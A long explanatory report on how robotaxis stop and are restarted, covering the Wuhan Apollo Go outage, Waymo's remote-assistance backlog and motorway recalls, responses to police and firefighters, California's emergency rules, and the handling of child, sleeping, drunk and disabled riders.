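If the explanation is right, the failure that stopped the cars also cut off the people who could have restarted them. The vans in Pandey and colleagues' depot also stop when they lose contact. This is sensible in a depot, where a worker can walk over to a stopped van and there is little traffic behind it. On a ring road, the same rule leaves a car stopped in a fast lane.

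The lost connection might also explain why Lu's calls failed, if the phone in the car used the same network. A shortage of agents to answer passengers' calls would explain the failures equally well, and at least one passenger got through in seconds.

Zhu said that cars in this situation should ideally pull over to the roadside. China's rules are moving in the same direction. According to the ifeng commentary, a draft national standard completed in June 2026 requires an automated driving system to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance by itself. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the government introduced the mandatory standard in August and that it takes effect in July 2027.

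### Permission to put the fleet back on the road

After Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service on April 1, restarting the cars was no longer only the company's decision. Bloomberg's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported on April 29, citing unnamed sources, that three national agencies had called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review the vehicles' safety. China also stopped issuing new permits, so companies could not add cars to their fleets, begin new tests or expand to new cities.

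Robotaxis that already had permits kept running elsewhere. Two of Baidu's rivals, Pony AI and WeRide, said their services were operating normally. The pause kept fleets from growing while officials looked for similar weaknesses, but it didn't protect passengers in cars already on the road. If other companies' cars also stopped in the lane when they lost contact, their passengers faced the same risk until someone changed the software.

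The review ended in late June and cities gradually began issuing permits again, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). From early July, Wuhan residents posted pictures of Apollo Go cars on the streets, some with safety drivers inside. By August, passengers could book rides in three districts. FintecDaily describes these as suburban areas with simpler roads and reports that customers in one of them, Caidian, waited a long time without getting a car.

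Restarting a fleet with a few cars on quieter roads, some with a person at the wheel, is sensible. But Wuhan's passengers have no assurance that whatever stopped a hundred cars has been fixed, because neither Baidu nor the government has published what went wrong or what the company changed. The European Commission's rules require confirmation that the cause has gone before even one automated vehicle may leave its stopped state. Officials may well know the cause and what Baidu changed, but other robotaxi companies and foreign regulators could also use the information, especially as Baidu is expanding into Europe and the Middle East.

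### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars stopping mid-ride and standing in the street with their hazard lights on. Here the cars' driving systems and the company's remote assistance were both working, but there wasn't enough remote assistance.

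Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn to go. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request for a "confirmation check" before crossing. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut led to so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers on streets that were already congested.

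*China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars, which works out to an average of seven to nine dark traffic signals per car. Most of those crossings may have gone smoothly, but Waymo didn't say how many checks its cars requested or how long the slowest answers took.

When a robotaxi halts at a junction for a confirmation check, it won't set off until remote staff answer. The check therefore gives them a form of restart authority, even though people don't usually think of a car waiting at a junction as a stopped machine.

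#### How a queue forms

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 900 robotaxis are on the road and 20 remote assistants are on duty. If each check takes 30 seconds, the assistants can together answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day the cars send 10 a minute, so hardly any requests have to wait.

During a power cut, each moving car needs a check every 15 minutes on average. The fleet at first sends 60 requests a minute, but the assistants can answer only 40, so the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the growth slows and the queue levels off at about 300 cars, with a third of the fleet standing at junctions. The 600 cars still moving then send 40 requests a minute, and each request takes about seven and a half minutes to clear.

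Ten more assistants would raise capacity to 60 requests a minute, just enough to keep up. If the cars sent requests half as often, there would be only 30 a minute and almost no queue, with no extra staff. Reducing requests is cheaper and works immediately, whereas extra assistants would have little to do on most days and could be hard to find at short notice on a Saturday.

A real queue can be worse than this because waiting cars can block one another. Some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. Clearing such a jam may require releasing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. A remote assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive might release the fourth car in a line while the first is still waiting for permission.

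#### Crossing without an answer

Waymo said it had introduced the checks out of caution early in its service, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It has since begun giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". A car will presumably sometimes go ahead where it would once have waited for an answer.

That seems right for a junction where the car can detect that its turn has come. An assistant looking through the same cameras would add little, and a car that waits seven minutes is itself a hazard. A check is more valuable when something unusual is happening, such as police directing traffic by hand, as they were at some junctions that day.

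Outsiders could judge the change more easily if Waymo published how often its assistants had answered "no". If they almost never did, the checks were mostly causing delay, but if they refused one request in 50, dropping the checks at 7,000 junctions could have led to up to 140 bad crossings in a day.

Waymo also paused its service during the power cut. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Someone who could see the whole fleet was deciding which cars should move and when, which the staff answering individual requests could not do.

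### What remote assistants can and cannot do

One remote assistant can help many cars in turn by answering queries, approving manoeuvres or talking to passengers, because each car's automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving. But an assistant can't get a car moving again if its ADS has failed, because the ADS has to carry out the advice.

Remote assistants see only what the cameras show and can't do anything physical, so they may have to send someone even when they can see exactly what is wrong. Gioino reports that Waymo's cars cannot close their own doors and that the company has paid DoorDash delivery workers to shut doors that passengers left open.

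Remote driving, in which a person elsewhere steers and brakes, would help in some cases where remote assistance can't. Its weakness, as with Navya's shuttle, is delay on the data link. During a quarter-second delay, a car travels about 3.5 metres at 50 km/h, but only about 40 centimetres at 6 km/h, the European limit for repositioning a stopped vehicle. Remote driving could therefore be a reasonable way to bring a stranded car to the kerb, even if it were too risky in ordinary traffic.

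Help from remote staff would not have done much in Wuhan if the connection had failed. When a robotaxi can't move itself and remote staff can't move it, someone has to come in person. In Wuhan, police and company staff towed the cars away. In San Francisco, emergency crews have complained of having to move stalled robotaxis themselves.

### Moving again with a pedestrian underneath

A collision in San Francisco in October 2023 shows the danger of having stopped robotaxis move off sooner and with fewer queries, even if events in Wuhan and San Francisco seem to favour it. A robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in the city, stopped after hitting a pedestrian. It then set off again to pull over, with the pedestrian beneath it. It dragged the pedestrian 20 feet (about 6 metres), according to Gioino.

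Pulling over after a minor collision is usually good practice, and Zhu wanted the cars in Wuhan to do it. For this car, staying in the lane would have been much safer. The initial stop was right, but the decision to move caused the harm that followed.

Even at 6 km/h, a car covers 20 feet in under four seconds, so driving slowly would not have solved the problem. A remote assistant who was already watching would have had to recognise what was happening and send a stop command in that time. After a collision, someone therefore has to establish where the injured person is and approve any movement before the car moves.

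Remote staff may struggle to tell whether someone is under a stopped robotaxi, because its cameras may not show what is underneath. A technician working out of sight inside a robot cell can use a padlock to prevent a restart, but a pedestrian under a car has no such lock. The nearest substitute would be for the car to stay still after any contact with a person until somebody at the scene has looked underneath, perhaps a passenger or a bystander speaking to staff over the car's intercom.

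Some of these waits will be unnecessary, for example when a car has touched only a traffic cone or the pedestrian is already standing on the pavement. Blocking a lane for five minutes is still better than risking driving over someone, provided that the wait ends once a person has checked.

### When nobody answers

Cars that lose contact with their staff still need a default action. Braking is a reasonable default for a moving train whose driver doesn't answer an alarm. For a car already stopped in a fast lane, continuing to wait may be the most dangerous choice, but waiting is essential if someone is under the car. The default should therefore depend on why the car stopped, roughly as follows.

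| Reason for the stop | What the car should do if nobody answers |
|---|---|
| A dark traffic light, with the junction clear | Take its turn and cross |
| A lost connection, with the driving system working | Drive to the nearest safe place off the carriageway and park |
| A collision with a person, or contact that the sensors can't identify | Stay still until somebody at the scene has checked around and beneath the car |
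| A fault in the driving system | Stay still, warn approaching traffic and wait for a recovery crew |

The European Commission's rules allow this, because the ADS's own checks can provide the confirmation they require. Deciding which row applies is the difficult part. A car that mistakes a collision with a person for a harmless bump will apply the wrong default, so it should treat any contact as the third case when the classification is uncertain. The second case needs similar care, because a faulty computer could report only a lost connection when the driving system has also failed. A short self-test before moving would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

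Passengers could help with the second case. A button for requesting that the car move to the roadside would have helped Lu more than another call to a busy hotline. The car would still check that the way was clear, so a frightened or mistaken passenger couldn't send it into a lorry. Passengers could request a restart but not order one, much as they can request a stop with "Pull over."

The company also needs enough people to handle the cars that must stay where they are. In the illustrative queue, 20 assistants could keep up with about 600 moving cars during a power cut, so a company with 900 would have to take some off the road or reduce the number of help requests per car. A regulator could base fleet limits on this kind of calculation. China's permits would be a convenient way to do this because they already control how many cars a company may add.

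The calculation would need a practical test, because a company may not know how well its cars, phone lines and recovery crews will work together. One test could be to cut the connection to a few dozen robotaxis late at night, with an attendant in each, and measure how long it takes to clear the last car from the road.

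## How police and firefighters stop driverless cars

In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancé were returning to San Francisco in a Waymo when it reached roadworks on Highway 101. The car tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car chased it, and someone in the patrol car repeatedly shouted "Stop Waymo". Slade recalled in ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) that the Waymo kept going past the roadworks and left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

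Stopping in a motorway lane is usually dangerous, but an immediate stop was probably the safest choice here because a coned-off lane has little traffic behind and may have workers ahead. The patrol had the authority to order a stop and could see the danger clearly, but had no control that would stop the car.

Slade's car was probably one of seven Waymos that entered closed motorway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. In six similar incidents in Phoenix in April, Waymos had driven past signs closing the ramps. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the regulator NHTSA, explains that the cars had failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted motorway driving on May 19 and later recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. Every car that could drive without a person had received the recall update by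 June 29.

The update also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". A car that again fails to recognise roadworks might therefore not benefit from this improvement either.

On November 6, highway patrol officers on another Bay Area motorway, I-280, were holding traffic behind their cars while a crew cleared debris. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, reports that a Waymo edged towards a gap beside them and the officers closed the gap. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, says the car tried to speed past in the fast lane. In both accounts, the officers had to use their own cars as a barrier, which can work when traffic is nearly stationary but would be much more dangerous at motorway speed.

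Three more Waymos drove into closed lanes near Burlingame at about the same time. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's motorways starting November 11, until it shows it has fixed the problem, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports. Waymo then suspended driverless motorway rides in all its markets (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*).

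### Recognising an officer's instruction

To follow an officer's signal, a driverless car has to detect it, determine whether the sender has authority and whether the signal is meant for the car, and choose a manoeuvre. Flashing lights behind the car could mean "pull over" if they belong to a patrol car, or "let me past" if they belong to an ambulance. A human driver can usually tell which from what the other vehicle does next. Hand signals are harder to interpret because a firefighter waving traffic back may look much like a pedestrian waving to a friend.

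Tandon and colleagues argue that the usual design of driverless cars makes it difficult for them to respond to police and firefighters. Separate parts of the software detect objects, predict their movements, plan a path and control the car, but no part explicitly deals with a person who may overrule the normal traffic rules, such as an officer who waves a car through a red light. Such scenes are also rare in the training data.

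During a traffic stop, the officer decides when the car may move again, so a driverless car needs to wait for permission to leave as well as recognise the order to stop. In 2022, San Francisco police pulled over a driverless car that was travelling at night without headlights. According to Tandon and colleagues, who cite the broadcaster KTVU, the car stopped, moved forward briefly after the officer walked away, then stopped again with its hazard lights on. It may have been moving to a better place to wait, but the officer had no way of knowing that.

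Draft guidance for the new United Nations regulations covers instructions from "road safety agents". According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a British proposal dated April 29, 2026, the automated driving system (ADS) must have strategies for detecting and responding to these instructions. Examples include orders to pull over, give way, move out of the way, avoid a particular road and not overtake. An order not to overtake would cover the traffic break on I-280.

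The proposal mentions lights, sirens, audio messages, written signs and messages on a vehicle's light bar as ways to give an instruction. The summary doesn't list hand signals, but a good interpretation of the rule would include them, because an officer directing traffic at a dark junction may have few other ways to give instructions.

Manufacturers may also rely on remote staff or let the officer drive the car. These options are reasonable for a car waiting at a police cordon, where a half-minute delay may do little harm. They are too slow for a car speeding through roadworks, so the ADS has to recognise at least the basic order to stop. The guidance explains the regulations but adds no duties, so a lot will depend on whether assessors ask manufacturers to show that the ADS can recognise that order.

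### Cars in the way of ambulances and fire engines

Most complaints from emergency services are about cars that stopped in the wrong place. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked the state to reject Waymo's plan to offer commercial rides throughout the city. Its letter described 911 calls about driverless cars blocking traffic, and some of the unplanned stops apparently lasted hours, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The authority thought many other stops had gone unreported because they happened late at night and because few people would think to call 911 about a stationary car.

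In August 2023, days after California allowed Cruise to run a commercial service around the clock, its cars blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. At the time, the state's DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, but it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet instead. Tandon and colleagues report that San Francisco's transport agency also complained that robotaxis blocked fire stations, entered emergency scenes and needed complicated steps before anyone could drive them by hand.

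These complaints don't show how often driverless cars obstruct emergency crews. The city was collecting cases while opposing the companies' expansion, and in its letter it counted traffic jams as well as emergencies. But even a low rate would be a concern, because a single car in front of a fire station can delay a crew.

In Austin in 2026, a driverless car stopped in the road near a shooting that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. The car obstructed an ambulance heading to the victims until first responders steered it out of the way by hand. Tandon and colleagues, citing Axios, attribute the failure to the car's perception and planning. The automated driving system may have classified stopping as cautious, but it was harmful here because the ambulance needed the road.

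The responders in Austin could solve the problem because the car had controls they could use. They couldn't have steered a vehicle without a wheel or pedals, such as Tesla's Cybercab, and would have had to get remote staff to move it or find a way to push or tow it.

Those staff can be hard to reach, as happened during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times that day. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo's chief executive personally, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation.

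### California's 30-second and two-minute rules

A California law in force since July 1, 2026 requires companies operating driverless cars to run a free telephone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds, according to the text published by FindLaw. Each car must also have a voice link that lets a nearby official reach remote staff within 30 seconds. Those staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs.

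The deadline covers only answering the call, and there is no limit on how long the staff may then take to act. At 60 mph, a car travels half a mile (800 metres) in 30 seconds, and a pursuing officer would still have to explain which car needed to stop. The voice link is no help until the officer is beside the car. If the law had applied in May, it probably would have done little for Slade, but it should help when a stationary car is blocking an ambulance.

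| What the officer does | What it can achieve | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Signals with lights, a siren, voice or hands | Stops or redirects a moving car | The car has to recognise and obey the signal |
| Uses the car's voice link | Gets remote staff to hold the car still or move it | The officer has to be near the car |
| Calls the company's emergency line | Gets the same help from a distance | Staff have to identify the right car |
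| Uses a manual override | Immobilises the car or drives it away | Some cars may not have one |
| Disconnects the car's power | Disables the car | The car may then be harder to move |
| Orders the company to clear an area | Directs its whole fleet away | A car that cannot move stays where it is |

#### Who gets the controls

If a driverless car has a manual override that lets someone on the spot move it, the statute requires the company to give police and firefighters access to the override. The statute doesn't require companies to fit one. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists access to overrides among the new requirements, which can make overrides sound more widely available than they are.

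SB 1246, a bill before the state Assembly in June 2026, proposed further rules on overrides and on local technicians who could help at the scene (Assembly Committee on Transportation, *SB 1246*, 2026). A technician could help clear a disabled car, but even one stationed ten minutes away would arrive too late for the most urgent cases. An override that a firefighter can use immediately is better for those.

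The statute doesn't cover doors either. An officer has to get into the car to use a steering wheel, so remote staff need a way to unlock the doors. Firefighters could break a window, but that would take time and might injure a passenger sitting beside it.

Each company must give responders a plan explaining how to approach its car, tell whether it is driving itself, disconnect its electrical supply and remove it from the road. The plans must now include more detail, such as how to use the voice link and any override. The law also requires companies to train police and firefighters on any override. An industry guide, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for First Responder Interactions* (2024), recommends a standard framework for the plans, which should help because a fire crew may meet several companies' cars in one shift. Putting the override in the same place in every car would help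 more, because responders would not have to look up its location in an emergency.

Large driverless lorries are exempt from the statutory requirements for a voice link and override access, but the DMV may set its own rules for them. It should do so, because a broken-down lorry can block far more of a road than a taxi can.

#### An order to leave

Emergency officials may also send a company a message telling its cars to leave or avoid an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet accordingly. The message must include an initial duration, which the official can extend.

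The California DMV's announcement says that any car already inside an avoidance area must leave and no others may enter, which sounds stricter than the statute. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department reworded its definition of an avoidance area after commenters objected that the draft went beyond the law. The final wording requires the company to "issue direction" to its fleet and sets no deadline for the last car to leave.

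On clear streets this may make little difference, since a car 300 metres inside the boundary can drive out in 36 seconds at 30 km/h. But streets around a shooting soon fill with police cars and stopped traffic, and a departing robotaxi may get in the way of an arriving ambulance. Sometimes it would be better for the car to pull into a side street and wait. Officials should be able to specify an exit route or tell the cars to stay put, which they can do through the telephone line if the area order isn't specific enough.

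The DMV can now limit how many cars a company operates, and where and when they run, without revoking the company's permit. The DMV's motorway order against Waymo is one example. Police can also issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, but the notice carries no specified penalty.

Companies must report immobilisations, which are stops in a traffic lane after which somebody has to retrieve or drive the car. The report must include whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. A car that blocks an ambulance for five minutes and then leaves by itself may not count. If the DMV wants to know how often driverless cars delay emergency crews, it should require reports of those stops too.

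### Impostors, traffic cones and people in the road

A thief in a high-visibility jacket could stop a driverless car that obeys anyone who looks like an officer. Human drivers face the same problem, but they can hesitate, ask questions or drive to a busier street, while a passenger in a robotaxi may not have those options.

A driverless car should stop for any signal that plausibly comes from a police officer or firefighter, without first demanding proof. An officer running towards the car has no time to prove who they are, and a firefighter may be standing beside a live power line. Once stopped, the car should keep its doors locked while remote staff check what is happening. They can look for a fire engine or patrol car, speak to the person outside and call the local dispatcher. An instruction to unlock the car or drive it somewhere needs more checking than an instruction to stop, because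 an impostor could use it to reach or abduct a passenger.

Some checks have to be brief. If a fire crew is trying to get a hose past the car, the car should move as soon as staff can see the crew and a clear path, without waiting for someone to verify a badge number. California lets only police and firefighters use the override, but its statute doesn't explain how staff should recognise them. Staff would probably learn more about this from regular joint exercises than from a longer response plan.

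An order to clear an area should have stronger authentication because a fake one could affect many vehicles at once, like a false radio stop signal on a railway. When an official wants to begin issuing such orders, the statute gives a company 30 business days to supply the necessary information. Both sides can use that time to agree on how to verify a message, so that checking it takes little of the two minutes during an emergency.

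#### Bystanders who block the car

People can also stop a driverless car without impersonating police or firefighters. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Standing in front of a slow-moving car may work too, since the car has to avoid hitting people.

A bystander who sees a robotaxi about to drive over a fire hose, or notices a person trapped beneath it, may have no way to intervene except to step in front of it. This is dangerous because it works only if the car detects the person and has room to brake. For cars that are already stationary, a clearly marked voice link for the public would be safer, though pranksters would use it too.

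The same caution lets harassers trap a rider by standing in the car's way. Waymo suggests calling 911 or changing the destination in the app, but neither immediately clears the road, so the car may stay where it is until police arrive.

When harassers block a driverless car, letting it push forward would be worse than keeping it stopped, because the person in front might be a firefighter ordering it to stop or a pedestrian who has fallen. If the road behind is clear, the car could back away and take another route, but a car that did this automatically could also leave a real police stop. Staff who can see and hear the scene are better placed to decide. If the car can't back away, they can keep the doors locked, talk to the rider and use any outside speaker to warn the harassers that police are coming.

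The company should answer a threatened rider as quickly as it answers the police. California's 30-second rule applies only to calls from emergency officials, but these include 911 dispatchers, so a rider can call 911 and the dispatcher can call the company's emergency line. Staff there must be able to move the car at the dispatcher's direction. If there is a safe way out, this could get the rider away before a patrol car arrives.

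## Children, sleeping riders and impaired riders

Anderson and colleagues assumed that everyone aboard their driverless concept vehicles would be responsible for their own safety, following a 2016 paper on early driverless ride services. Their study participants were all adults, aged 19 to 71.

The assumption simplifies the design of a stop button, but it leaves out many of the people who most need a self-driving car. In 2026 Mothers Against Drunk Driving, two organisations of blind people and a foundation for older people wrote to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to support Waymo's expansion, according to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). In Texas, the head of an epilepsy charity welcomed the service for people whose medical conditions limit their driving, in a statement Waymo published in August. A rider having a seizure can't press a stop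 button, and a drunk rider may press it for no good reason.

### Children travelling alone

California forbids children to ride alone in driverless taxis, even if a parent books the ride. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger services, decided in 2020 that "no one under 18 may travel unaccompanied, regardless of whoever chartered the vehicle". Waymo asked the commission to change the rule, but it refused, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Complaint says Waymo violated state permit by transporting unaccompanied minors* (2026).

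Waymo allows some teenagers to ride alone in other states. It introduced accounts for 14- to 17-year-olds in Phoenix in July 2025 (Waymo, 2025). It has since lowered the minimum age to 13 and added seven cities, including Nashville in September 2026. The table compares its rules with California's.

| Where | Under 13 | 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| California, with any company | Only with an adult | Only with an adult |
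| Phoenix, Nashville, San Antonio, Dallas, Houston, Tampa, Orlando and Miami, with Waymo | Only with an adult | Alone, with a teen account |
| Waymo's other cities | Only with an adult | Only with an adult |

The age limits depend on more than what a child can manage. A 15-year-old may take a Waymo alone in San Antonio but not in Austin, about 80 miles away in the same state. One likely reason is that riders in Austin book through Uber's app. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Waymo might consider letting teenagers ride through such partners.

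A parent sets up a teen account by sending an invitation from their own Waymo account. The teenager books rides on their own phone and may bring guests aged 13 or over, as long as nobody sits in the driver's seat. The parent gets a receipt for every trip but can follow the car only if the teenager shares the trip. If something goes wrong, support staff contact the teenager and may add the parent to the call. Waymo lists no way for a parent to stop the car or change its destination. It doesn't mention a separate stop control for teenagers either, so they apparently have the same "Pull over" button as adults.

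Giving teenagers the same stop button as adults is probably right. A weaker one would give less control to the only person in the car who can smell smoke. Teenagers and adults differ more after the stop, because an adult on an unfamiliar street at 11 p.m. can usually find a way home and a 13-year-old may not be able to. Waymo's staff can send another car to finish a teenager's trip, which makes a mistaken stop much less serious.

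Guests are a weak point. The parent whom staff call is the account holder's, and the child in trouble may be somebody else's.

There seem to be no published figures on how often teenagers press "Pull over", or whether they misjudge danger more often than adults do.

#### Finding children who should not be there

Some children in California ride alone despite the ban. Particle.news' *Gig Workers Urge CPUC to Suspend Waymo Over Alleged Rides* reports that a Waymo lawyer acknowledged in January 2026 that parents had used the service for minors. In March, unions complained to the CPUC. According to SEIU 1021, a branch of the Service Employees International Union, the unions asked whether Waymo had reasonable safeguards, such as age verification. The unions represent human drivers who compete with Waymo, but the lawyer's statement supports their basic claim.

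Account holders in California have to confirm that they are at least 18. This does little to stop a parent from booking a ride for a child, so Waymo also uses cabin cameras to check during the trip. If the system flags a possible minor, a support agent calls the car and asks the rider's age. One rider told the agent she was 31, according to *Waymo Is Carding Some Riders. It’s a New Form of Flattery* (2026). Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Robotaxis Are Now Asking Riders To Prove Their Age* describes a similar call to a 35-year-old engineer and says the system reportedly also flagged a passenger with dwarfism.

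Most adults who are mistakenly flagged as children can correct the error in a few seconds of conversation, but a rider with dwarfism might have to do so on every trip. Staff could note on the account that the holder is an adult, though a parent could still hand the phone to a child.

In a 2016 plan included in SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026), Uber argued that identity checks by its drivers would expose riders' names, home addresses and dates of birth, and would exclude people without photo identification.

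Once staff know a child is alone in the car, they have to decide what the car should do. Pulling over at once would enforce the rule but could leave the child by a busy road. Uber recognised this problem in its plan, accepting that a driver worried about the neighbourhood or the time of day might reasonably finish the trip and report it afterwards.

The same approach would suit a robotaxi. The car could continue to the destination, or return to the pick-up point if a parent was waiting there, while an agent stayed on the line. Waymo could then penalise the account holder. The company has given the CPUC its own procedure for these cases. The commission approved Waymo's updated safety plan in August 2026, but the approval letter has no explanation of what the car does.

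California may eventually relax its ban on unaccompanied minors in driverless taxis. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a draft ruling from September, settles other questions about the taxis and leaves this one to a later decision.

### Riders who do not wake up

Emergency crews in Austin call passengers who fall asleep in robotaxis "sleepers". The city recorded 99 sleeper calls in Waymo's first nine months there, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 in 2025. Robotaxi companies don't publish figures, so it is hard to tell what share of rides lead to such calls.

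A taxi driver can shake a sleeping passenger awake. In a robotaxi, several people have to make decisions before anybody touches the rider.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The car arrives | The rider stays in the seat | Nobody yet |
| Staff try to wake the rider | A remote assistant talks through the speakers and looks through the cabin cameras | The assistant |
| The rider doesn't respond | The assistant calls 911 | The assistant, often under a company rule that requires the call |
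| The call reaches Austin's dispatchers | They treat it as a possible heart attack if the assistant can't tell whether the rider is breathing | The dispatcher |
| A crew reaches the car | They open the door, wake the rider and check for illness | The crew |

Only about 3% of these calls end with a trip to hospital, which would be about three of Austin's 99. Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, told the city council that the calls were "very resource-heavy" and that most of the riders needed no further treatment.

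The assistant who makes the call has little choice, because a sleeping rider and a dying one can look alike on camera. Waiting longer would give more sleepers time to wake up, but it would delay help for the few who are ill. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on a six-minute ride in Los Angeles, and firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the car had arrived. The delay did him no harm, but help would have come far too late for someone whose heart had stopped.

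Waymo could send one of its own employees to knock on the window when the assistant can clearly see the rider breathing and moving. That would free ambulance crews and make the company pay for more of the problem. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Transport Topics that companies lose much of their incentive to act when somebody else takes responsibility. If the assistant isn't sure the rider is breathing, an ambulance is still the right choice, and attempts to wake the rider should last no more than a few minutes.

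#### What a breathing sensor could change

A sensor that measured breathing could help the assistant decide whether to call 911. Suppose it raised an alarm for nine in ten riders who needed hospital and one in ten who were only asleep (both figures are invented). If Austin's 3% also applied to San Francisco's 250 sleepers a year, seven or eight of them would need hospital. Calling 911 only after an alarm would cut the calls from 250 to about 31 a year, but would miss a rider who needed hospital about once every 16 months.

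That is a poor trade-off if nobody checks the riders the sensor classifies as healthy. The sensor would be more useful for speeding up ambulance calls than for preventing them. The operator could send an ambulance immediately after an alarm and an employee after a normal reading.

It could also catch illness before the car arrives. A rider who loses consciousness two minutes into a 40-minute trip may seem to be asleep for the rest of it. Cabin monitoring has already helped in a more obvious emergency. In December 2025 a passenger gave birth in a Waymo on her way to hospital in San Francisco. The car detected "unusual activity", and a remote assistant called her and contacted 911.

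Garmin's Autoland checks on a silent pilot with the prompt "Are you alert?" The same prompt would annoy robotaxi passengers, who have every right to sleep. Staff who suspect that a passenger is ill also have to decide whether the car should stop. An ambulance can find a parked car more easily, but if a hospital is two minutes away, it might be better to keep going. The 911 dispatcher is the best person to make this decision because they know where the ambulances are.

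### Drunk and confused riders

A robotaxi is a good way for a drunk person to get home. Waymo promotes its cars for that purpose, and has shown one at a Mothers Against Drunk Driving event with a decal encouraging people to "designate a driver". A drunk passenger is not driving, but may still misuse the doors, the stop button and, in some cars, the steering wheel.

Waymo tells riders not to touch the wheel or the gear shift. Its January 2026 safety plan, which SEIU filed with the complaint, describes an automatic stop when someone interferes with the car's exterior sensors. It describes no automatic stop when a rider grabs the wheel, but staff may end the trip, suspend the account or report the rider to the police.

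If a drunk passenger pulls the steering wheel, the automated driving system should keep control of the steering if it can, because the pull could swerve the car into the next lane. The Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) locks out a pilot's sideways commands during a recovery for a similar reason. But the passenger may have pulled the wheel after seeing something frightening, so the car could treat the pull as a stop request and call staff.

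Zoox's robotaxi and Tesla's Cybercab have no steering wheel, which prevents the problem altogether. But first responders also lose the control that they used in Austin to move a driverless car out of an ambulance's way.

Doors are harder to make safe. Waymo's cars warn a rider who opens a door when a cyclist or other road user is approaching, but a very drunk rider may ignore the warning. Locking the door would protect that rider but could trap someone escaping a fire. If a rider opens a door while the car is moving, it would be better for the car to slow down and stop at the roadside if possible, and for an agent to speak to the rider at once.

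A confused rider may also press "Pull over" repeatedly. Waymo limits how often riders can honk the horn from the app, to spare bystanders. A similar limit on the stop button would be dangerous, because a later press may signal a real emergency. Similarly, on European trains, a driver who has acknowledged one false alarm may fail to notice a real one later.

Pressing "Pull over" ends the trip early, so the main danger of pressing it needlessly may be that a drunk passenger gets out far from home. But a queasy passenger has good reason to press it, because under Waymo's published rules vomiting in the car can cost $50 if the rider reports the mess and $100 if they don't. The car should wait at the kerb until an agent has found out whether the passenger wants to continue.

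Agents also need to be careful not to mistake illness for drunkenness. Low blood sugar or a stroke can cause slurred speech and confusion, and a sick rider may insist that nothing is wrong. An agent who hears slurred speech should ask about illness before deciding that the stop was a mistake.

#### Whether a drunk passenger counts as a driver

Anderson and colleagues use an engineering definition from the standards body SAE, in which a passenger has no role in operating the vehicle. The new United Nations rules likewise give a robotaxi's passenger no duty to take over the driving. On this view, someone drunk in the back seat of a robotaxi is no more a driver than someone drunk in an ordinary taxi, and pressing a stop button doesn't make them one.

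Drink-driving laws differ from place to place, and a court would look at the local wording and at what the person did, rather than rely on engineering definitions. A passenger who climbed into the front and took the wheel would have a much weaker defence than one who pressed "Pull over". A legislature could remove any doubt by stating that asking a driverless taxi to stop is not driving. Otherwise, a drunk rider who smells smoke might hesitate to press the button for fear of arrest.

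### Stop buttons that some riders cannot use

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium wanted the stop control to be "reasonably accessible", but its deterrents to misuse can make the control less accessible. Requiring a rider to lift a cover with one hand and press a button with the other would prevent many toddlers and some drunk adults from using it, but also a rider who has the use of only one arm. A button high on the wall may be out of reach for someone who can't raise their arm that high.

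A deterrent that reduces other people's needless stops would also cause these riders to miss stops they need. They may also be less able to escape if the car doesn't stop. The CPUC requires companies to make their safety measures accessible to passengers with limited mobility, impaired vision or other disabilities, so a deterrent that keeps them from stopping the car is hard to justify in California.

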